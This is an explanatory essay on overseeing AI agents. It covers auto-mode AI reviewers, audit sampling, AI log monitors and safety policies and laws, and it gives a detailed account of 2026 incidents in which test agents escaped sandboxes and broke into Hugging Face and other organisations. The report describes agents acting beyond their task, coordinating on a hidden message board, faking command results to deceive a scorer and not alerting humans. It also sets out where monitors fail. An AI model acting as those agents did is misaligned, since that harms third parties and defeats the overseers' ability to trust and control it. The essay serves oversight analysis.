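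By August, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. About half of active users of the command-line version had written their own rules to allow shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. So people who tire of approving actions don't necessarily set careful limits instead.

### Approval by another AI model

Anthropic's response was *auto mode*, in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. It became the default on most subscriptions in August 2026 and later on the remaining plans. Most file reads and project edits skip this review. By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as sending sensitive data externally, deleting cloud storage in bulk, changing the live version of a product, and merging code that no person has approved. If the review service returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the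 action, as an interlock's valve closes when it loses power.

After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run there is usually nobody to ask, so the agent keeps working without taking the blocked action.

In the experiment with the testers, the AI reviewer blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the AI reviewer had allowed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the total to 943. When people approve commands this carelessly, adding their check to the AI review is hardly worth the interruption.

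Results from real use also favor auto mode, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose the mode themselves, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Similarly, an engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four agents at once without approving their steps, but goes back to checking each action when the work affects other teams.

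### Access and authority

Permissions and sandboxes limit an agent's *access*, which is what its tools and keys let it do. Access is almost always wider than the agent's *authority*, which is what the person who gave it the task meant it to do.

In the delivery example, suppose the agent notices that the shop also charges $15 for delivery on foreign orders above $50. It takes this for the same bug and removes that charge too. The agent is allowed to read the file, edit it, run the tests and upload the result, and it costs $3 to run, far below its cap. The tests pass because none covers foreign orders. The developer sees that domestic delivery is now free and merges the changes. But the foreign charge was intentional, and without it the shop loses $6,000 a week on 400 orders.

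A computer can enforce a spending cap by adding up the bills, but following the instruction "do not exceed the task" takes judgment about what the developer wanted. She could have banned changes to foreign delivery, but only if she had thought of it beforehand. Asking the agent to list every change in the software's behaviour before the merge would be more practical, though the agent might leave one out.

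In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent can delete branches on a server that colleagues share, but the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine. The AI reviewer is supposed to block the deletion because the request was vague and the action can't be undone.

Such cases are hard for the reviewer. In March, Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said earlier for permission.

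A stricter reviewer misses less but blocks more ordinary actions. Anthropic's system uses a quick first check, then a slower second check on anything the first flags. The first check alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. With both checks, the system missed 17% of the 52 and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. An agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day would be needlessly interrupted 85 times with the first check alone and four times with both. A company could reasonably accept 85 interruptions for an agent that handles payments, but probably not for one that edits a test website.

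*GenAI*, a chapter of the 2026 oversight report from FINRA, which supervises US brokers, warns that agents may act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority". It adds that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make an agent's results hard to trace or explain, which makes the agent hard to audit. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to require human involvement, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions and decisions. The chapter doesn't report how often either problem occurs.

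FINRA's staff have since spoken to numerous firms about their agents. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert describes types of agents that firms are beginning to explore, including some that execute trades and some that look for market manipulation. He notes that agents lack the unspoken knowledge that does much to keep human employees within their authority. His article creates no new legal duties, but existing rules still apply. An agent's orders have to pass the broker's pre-trade controls like any others, though those controls don't stop the agent from sending a client a misleading e-mail.

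### How much people can audit

If the limits don't catch a mistake, somebody has to find it in the log. A useful log holds each action and its result, the time, and the rule or person that allowed it. FINRA also suggests recording which version of the model a firm used, since an update can change how an agent behaves. Some laws require logs. The agent must not be able to alter the log. Claude Code's reviewer, by default, blocks attempts to write to the record of a session. A company is safer if it also keeps a copy where the agent's keys don't work, because the safety of that copy doesn't depend on the reviewer's judgment.

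Few companies can read everything in such a log. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and a person needs three minutes to check one. If she checks a random share s of them, the chance that she sees at least one of n harmful acts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

| Share checked | Hours of work per day | Chance of missing a single harmful act | Harmful acts until the chance of catching one reaches half |
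|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 99% | 69 |
| 5% | 25 | 95% | 14 |
| 10% | 50 | 90% | 7 |

At 1%, an agent that does one harmful thing a week will probably carry on for more than a year before she catches it. These figures also assume that she recognises every harmful act she sees. If she recognises only half of them, it takes 139 acts to reach an even chance of catching one at 1%.

Random checks are useful for estimating how often agents go wrong, but they are a poor way to catch rare and serious harm. The company is more likely to catch such harm if it checks the riskiest actions first. If 500 of the 10,000 actions involve money or customers' data, the same five hours of review cover a fifth of them, and the chance of catching at least one harmful act in that group is more than half once there have been four. The reviewer would still miss the change to foreign delivery, because it looked like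 a routine edit.

The amount to review is also growing faster than the number of reviewers. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the volume of code changes in April 2026 was 3.1 times that of early 2025, while the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. A typical reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month, so careful review per person had not grown.

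Each change may also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. It also cites evidence that many AI-written changes receive no review.

### AI reviewers of the record

Since people can't read all the logs, companies increasingly use AI models to read them and pass on the suspicious parts. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI ran such a monitor on its own coding agents for five months, and it examined tens of millions of records and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. A person would need over 400 working years to read ten million records at five minutes each, but only about six months to review 1,000 alerts at an hour each. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system.

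The monitor found every case that employees had reported, and some that they had not. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many cases both the employees and the monitor missed. A company can estimate that number by planting known violations in the records. The safety firm Apollo Research tested Anthropic's auto mode in a similar way, by inserting invented attacks into real coding sessions. Auto mode's reviewer missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

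OpenAI's monitor originally checked an agent's actions only after the agent had taken them. AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that OpenAI wanted to shorten the delay and eventually block actions before they happened. A monitor that reads a record within a minute can still stop an agent that needs an hour to do serious damage, but it can't recall an e-mail or a payment that the agent has already sent.

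Reviewing actions one at a time also misses harm that only their combination causes. In July 2026 OpenAI described a long-running agent whose steps each looked acceptable but led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company therefore built a monitor that assesses where the whole sequence of actions is leading. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue.

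OpenAI tested this monitor by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the agent had previously misbehaved. Together with other new safeguards, the monitor caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI rated everything it missed as low severity. One miss was a command to shut down every program the agent could stop on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating seems partly due to luck.

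An AI reviewer may also share the weaknesses of the agent it checks, and a second check helps much less if it fails in the same cases as the first. In auto mode, both the agent and the reviewer are normally Claude models, so Anthropic can't assume that their errors are independent. A company could use another developer's model for the most important checks and have people check a sample of what the AI reviewer has approved.

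An agent's explanations can also mislead a reviewer. In auto mode, Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the reviewer so that a persuasive excuse can't affect the verdict. It also hides most of what the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. The reviewer judges mainly by the user's requests and the agent's actions, but it can't tell whether the agent looked up or made up the name of a file it wants to delete. Auditors have a further reason to rely on actions, because the written reasoning of some recent models is a less reliable record of how they reached a decision.

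A trader may obey the rules because he fears a fine or prison, but even a perfect audit can't deter an agent this way, because the agent has no money or career to lose. Its developers can use the audit to correct it by narrowing its permissions, retraining it, or turning each failure into a test for the next version, as OpenAI did. Penalties can deter only the company that deploys the agent, and only if it expects them to cost more than it saves by leaving the agent's logs unread.

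## The AI agent incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set limits on the agents and kept records of what they did, but it did not learn that they were responsible until 20 July. Anthropic and Google also had incidents that year, and OpenAI had another involving an Australian government website.

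### The limits on OpenAI's test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to attack a practice program and retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a *flag*, as proof of success. Its instructions allowed it to use only one specified flaw.

OpenAI describes the other limits in a technical report on the incident. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They could get software packages from an internal service that many agents shared, but OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. It had switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with cyberattacks, to measure what the models could do without them. Most agents used a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers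 could also use, but with more safeguards.

The agents exchanged messages, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. At Hugging Face, they ran their own commands on 41 machines that process datasets and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models or datasets.

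### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's report lists signs of trouble going back two months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents in the shared service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices both the messages and the internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
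| 4 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared service |
| 5 July | Responders find that somebody has gained full control of the service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |

OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The clearest example is the alert of 27 June. The monitoring tool worked and the responders found the right cause, but the test continued. Their decision is easier to understand because some suspicious activity is normal in a hacking test. However, the agents were attacking the service that supplied their software, which was not part of the test.

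OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see how important it was. Another team had seen it in May, but the information had not reached the people who decided whether the tests could resume. The exchange where Sarao traded and JPMorgan's surveillance staff had similar trouble acting on a warning.

The repairs of 5 and 6 July also failed quickly. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found, but agents were back on the internet within 47 hours of the rebuilt service going online.

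### How two companies found one incident

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. It shut the agents out on 13 July, less than two and a half days after they first extracted data from its systems. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know whose system it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the police.

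OpenAI read the announcement and contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It connected the attack to its own agents only because they caused a second incident. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert that agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys.

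The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its own investigation. Neither company could have established this link from its own records alone. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to start looking.

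Hugging Face's records were detailed enough to show how the attack developed. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of about 163 an hour. Hugging Face used AI to read its log and finished in hours what it says would normally take days. The commercial models it tried first had refused, because the log was full of real attack commands and the models' safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Companies that plan to audit agents with AI should check beforehand that their model will read such a log.

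### What the records established

OpenAI also invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on their six days at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 *transcripts*, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning.

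OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Some agents assigned work to others, and about 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

In the transcripts, agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another decided that the activity was malicious and took no part. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

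The records also led Wijk and colleagues to conclude that most agents were looking for information about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's report instead describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find the answers to the test. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct flags without using the permitted flaw. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way.

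OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The rule about the permitted flaw was therefore not enforced, like Knight Capital's $2 million cap, and an agent could have passed just by submitting its flag. The rule still affected the agents' behaviour, but many responded by trying to hide violations. If a company adds a stricter check, its agents may start trying to get around it.

#### How far to trust the transcripts

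Some agents falsified parts of the record. Wijk and colleagues found false command results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the false results in transcripts that OpenAI gave to its investigators, and is a practical reason to keep a copy of the log where the agent cannot access it.

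The transcripts were also too long for people to read. Many ran to millions of *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model processes. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read all 1,300, even if each were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They checked samples by hand and found mistakes, including a summary that did not make clear that an agent's contribution to Hugging Face's code was malicious. They saw no sign that the model was lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

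The main findings are still fairly reliable. The investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors and estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. The number of messages and the identities of the agents are therefore more certain than conclusions that depend on the model's interpretation of the agents' motives.

#### What the investigators could not examine

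OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigation excluded the first messages in May, the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's handling of the incident. The investigators could therefore establish what the agents did in July but not why staff let the test continue on 27 June, which matters at least as much for human oversight.

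OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. One reader, commenting on LessWrong under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the US. METR itself has called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that these investigations could take months.

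### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and cut the research sandboxes off from the shared service. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the research model or its close relatives, but six days later they found and shut down another version. A kill switch is of limited use without a complete list of what is running. OpenAI is now building tools to find and stop tests by type of agent or task.

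OpenAI also requires high-risk code to run in more strongly isolated sandboxes, behind two separate layers of network control. Its AI monitors, which read agents' reasoning, previously focused on internal programming work and now also cover training and testing.

The most important change may be to the rule for stopping tests. OpenAI wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI is also working on stopping tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

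At the average rate in Hugging Face's reconstruction, the agents would have taken about 160 actions in an hour, compared with 17,600 over the whole attack. Stopping them after an hour would have been too late to protect some credentials, which they obtained within minutes of their first successful attempt. But it would probably have prevented much of their spread, because they took most of 13 hours to get from access to one machine to administrative control of several groups of machines.

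OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident, so catching it is a weak test of how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

### Anthropic's search of old records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest case was in April.

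The tests took place in an outside partner's environment, which was misconfigured and let Claude reach the internet. Claude's task was to find hidden information, and it treated real systems on the internet as part of the exercise, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. In the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, many agents recognised that they were outside their task.

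Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic had not noticed them either, although it had the transcripts. It began searching on 23 July and found all three intrusions in about a day. The records had been good enough to reveal them for months, but nobody had searched them for intrusions.

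Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found six affected ones, according to Lowenstein's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. A random check of 1% of the runs would have had a 94% chance of missing all six. Reviewers would have had to read about 15,400 runs to have an even chance of including at least one affected run. Searching for a specific sign, such as an internet connection, is much more practical.

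Anthropic suspended its cyber tests on the day it began the review, and told the affected organisations on 27 July. It said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, despite the partner's role. European regulators similarly expect a trading firm to take responsibility for an algorithm it rents from a supplier.

### Detection and disclosure delays

The other two cases took months to come to light. On 18 June an OpenAI agent accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. In September Google confirmed an incident that had happened in May.

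In the table below, the delays run from the start of each incident. Ranges appear where only the month is known.

| Incident | Start | Developer knew | Developer first told outsiders | Delay before it knew | Delay before it told outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between OpenAI's agents | 12 May | About 26 May | 5 August | About 2 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days | 9 days |
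| Earliest Anthropic incident | April | 24 July | 27 July | 12 to 16 weeks | 13 to 17 weeks |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 6 to 11 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Google | May | By September | September | At most 5 months | 3 to 5 months |

The attack on Hugging Face has the shortest delays, partly because the victim noticed and announced it. When the victims noticed nothing, as in two of Anthropic's cases, detection depended on the developer's own audit. The table leaves out incidents that haven't been found or disclosed, so these delays may be shorter than is typical.

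A legal reporting deadline that started when the developer learned of an incident would shorten only the delay after that point. It might have brought the Medicare report forward by a few weeks, but it would hardly have sped up Anthropic's disclosure, because Anthropic told the affected organisations within three days of finding the problem. To shorten the delay before discovery, developers would have to search their records regularly instead of waiting until a rival discloses an incident.

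### Faulty limits or persistent agents

One explanation for these incidents is that people configured the limits badly, which can be fixed. Anthropic's case fits this explanation well, since the models should not have had an internet connection. OpenAI had also let thousands of agents share one service and had switched off safeguards that its customers' agents have. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that running models with the software and instructions it uses in its products could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. An AI reviewer that it offers to customers would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

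The test added to the problem. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Without them, far fewer agents might have looked for another way to pass.

The other explanation is that an agent pursuing a goal will try to get past any limit that stands in its way. The strongest evidence is how soon agents escaped again after OpenAI's repairs. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them work. The behaviour did not begin with hacking tests. On 8 May an agent filling in a spreadsheet needed files from the internet and tried to get access, though it was not allowed to use the internet. Real work also includes impossible tasks, such as summarising a file that no longer exists, so better test design cannot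 remove them all.

The agents sometimes held back, so "any limit" is too strong. One agent asked the others whether it could e-mail the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another objected. A second agent avoided actions that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines, although it continued with the attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious.

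Training also explains part of the persistence. OpenAI found that its research model had earned rewards for cheating and for exploring systems outside its task, and that the exploration became more common during one training run. Developers therefore caused the tendency at least partly by accident, through training, and may be able to reduce it. It is unlikely to be unique to OpenAI, since Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

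In cyber tests in July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be from 5% to 14%. Cyber tests give an agent both the tools and a reason to attack systems, so the rate for an agent that sorts invoices is probably much lower. But even if the rate were 100 times lower, a company whose agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day would have about eight tasks a day with unsanctioned actions.

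The two explanations are compatible. Poor configuration explains how the agents got out, and their training and impossible tasks explain why so many tried. Fixing the configuration is worthwhile, but the fixes have to withstand thousands of agents looking for a way through. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of getting through a barrier, at least one of 10,000 agents will almost certainly succeed. If there are two such barriers, independent of each other, and the agents cannot communicate, a single agent has to get through both, and the chance that any of the 10,000 does is about 1%.

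Most of that protection disappears if the agents can share what they find. Once one agent gets through the first barrier, it can tell the others how, and one of them will then almost certainly get through the second. OpenAI's two new layers of network control will therefore be much more effective if OpenAI also keeps the agents from exchanging messages.

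## AI developers' own limits and limits set by law

OpenAI chose the limits on its July tests, let the tests continue after a warning, and wrote the stricter rules that followed. Companies still set most of the limits on their own development of advanced AI. Several developers have published policies listing the safeguards they will have in place before they train or release a more dangerous model. EU law and some US state laws now require such policies but leave much of the content to the companies.

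### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to having stronger safeguards before going further if a model became able to do something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment.

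Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to competition. If one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its reasoning closely follows the two-firm game, in which each firm drops its limits because it expects to lose business by keeping them.

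Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the announcement of the new policy, adds two reasons that have little to do with rivals. First, the company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial did not settle the question, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Second, some of the planned safeguards may be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody can currently protect a model against the most capable states.

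The pledge had always had exceptions. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. From the second version on, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. While the old policy started from strict safeguards, the new one starts from weaker ones, which Anthropic promises to strengthen only if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

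The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to delay its work in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay to match its rivals if it has strong evidence that *all* those with such models have contained the risk. A single careless or secretive rival is therefore enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment. If each of five rivals independently has an 80% chance of providing the evidence, the chance that all five will do so is only about a third.

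Version 3.0 also raised a capability threshold. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced AI R&D-4 with a higher threshold, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. In July, Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross the new threshold if overall progress stayed steady, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

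Anthropic made these changes because it wanted the threshold to detect runaway acceleration, and it published each of them. But the timing resembles JPMorgan's in 2012, when the bank adopted a new risk model in the same month as a breach under the old one. When a company both measures a risk and defines the limit, outsiders can't easily tell whether a new definition is better or just more convenient for the company.

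To make up for the lost pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. An outside reviewer has to examine a risk report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version, though the trust that helps oversee the company can also ask for a review. About once a year, an outside reviewer also checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but not whether they worked, a gap similar to the one in Buncefield's audits.

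Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, and they still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, but they came to prefer the new policy to a pledge that Anthropic would not have kept. Their reasoning is a good defence of the company's honesty, but it also implies that the old limit would probably have failed as soon as it became burdensome.

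### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause allowing such adjustments.

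These conditions would stop OpenAI from quietly copying a careless competitor, but they still let the least careful developer determine how far the others can loosen their safeguards. The test of overall risk can also miss small increases that add up across companies. If a rival's system creates a 2% chance of a disaster, and five other companies each loosen their safeguards enough to add half a percentage point, the total risk rises to about 4.5%, even though each company can call its own contribution small.

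The clause probably still stands. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already under way. But on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify Astra as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability, and referred readers to the April 2025 announcement.

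OpenAI also decides what its framework means. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach the framework's "High" level for hacking. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had left out required safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July reportedly worked independently for days, so OpenAI would find it much harder to make that argument about them. A regulator can also misread a rule, but unlike OpenAI, it has no revenue to lose by reading the rule strictly.

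### The pauses of 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI accepted limits that its rivals did not have to match. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

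The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI has since introduced wider monitoring, which needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A rival without this monitoring could therefore run about 20% more of the same work on the same budget. A continuing disadvantage of this sort makes it hard for one developer to keep a limit that its rivals don't.

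On 20 September, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a central control that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. In July, its staff had taken five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping tests. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

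Anthropic suspended its cyber tests in July and also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. It went further in November, although there was no new incident to respond to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and behaviour. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he argued that the delay was "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would use up almost half of it.

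So companies do sometimes bear such costs alone, but the size of the costs is hard to judge. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training starts. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. The best evidence that the delay was real is the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, where a false statement could have legal consequences. It mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors.

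OpenAI's pauses followed embarrassing accidents and were partly in its own interest, since another escape could have driven away customers or led to stricter laws. Anthropic may also have gained a reputation for care. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds were buying them that day anyway. The pauses are still evidence against the simplest version of the two-firm game, in which neither company slows down. They are weaker evidence that companies would accept a long delay while a rival overtook them. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four advanced models between mid-October and 18 November.

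### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, which include those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or similar control. For most high-risk systems, nobody has to approve each decision. Article 12 requires the systems to log events automatically, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months.

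The EU postponed the start of the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, already apply. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

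In the US, the main laws so far come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Their main duties apply to developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| Law | Main duties | Who checks | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Design for human oversight, keep logs | Usually the developer first, then national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
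| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety policy and follow it, report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety policy, report serious incidents within 72 hours | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

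A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million in about ten minutes. The EU could fine the same company $1.5 billion. The American fines are therefore too small to deter a large developer by themselves, although a public finding that it broke its own safety policy might cost it more than the fine.

SB 53 also largely lets each company choose its own level of safety. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own policy, but the developer can change the policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore loosen its limits more easily than it can ignore them. Williams and Freund note that policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU, which helps explain why the laws require documents that the leading companies were already producing.

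Another gap concerns unreleased models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European requirements, covers released models but only some risks from internal use. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

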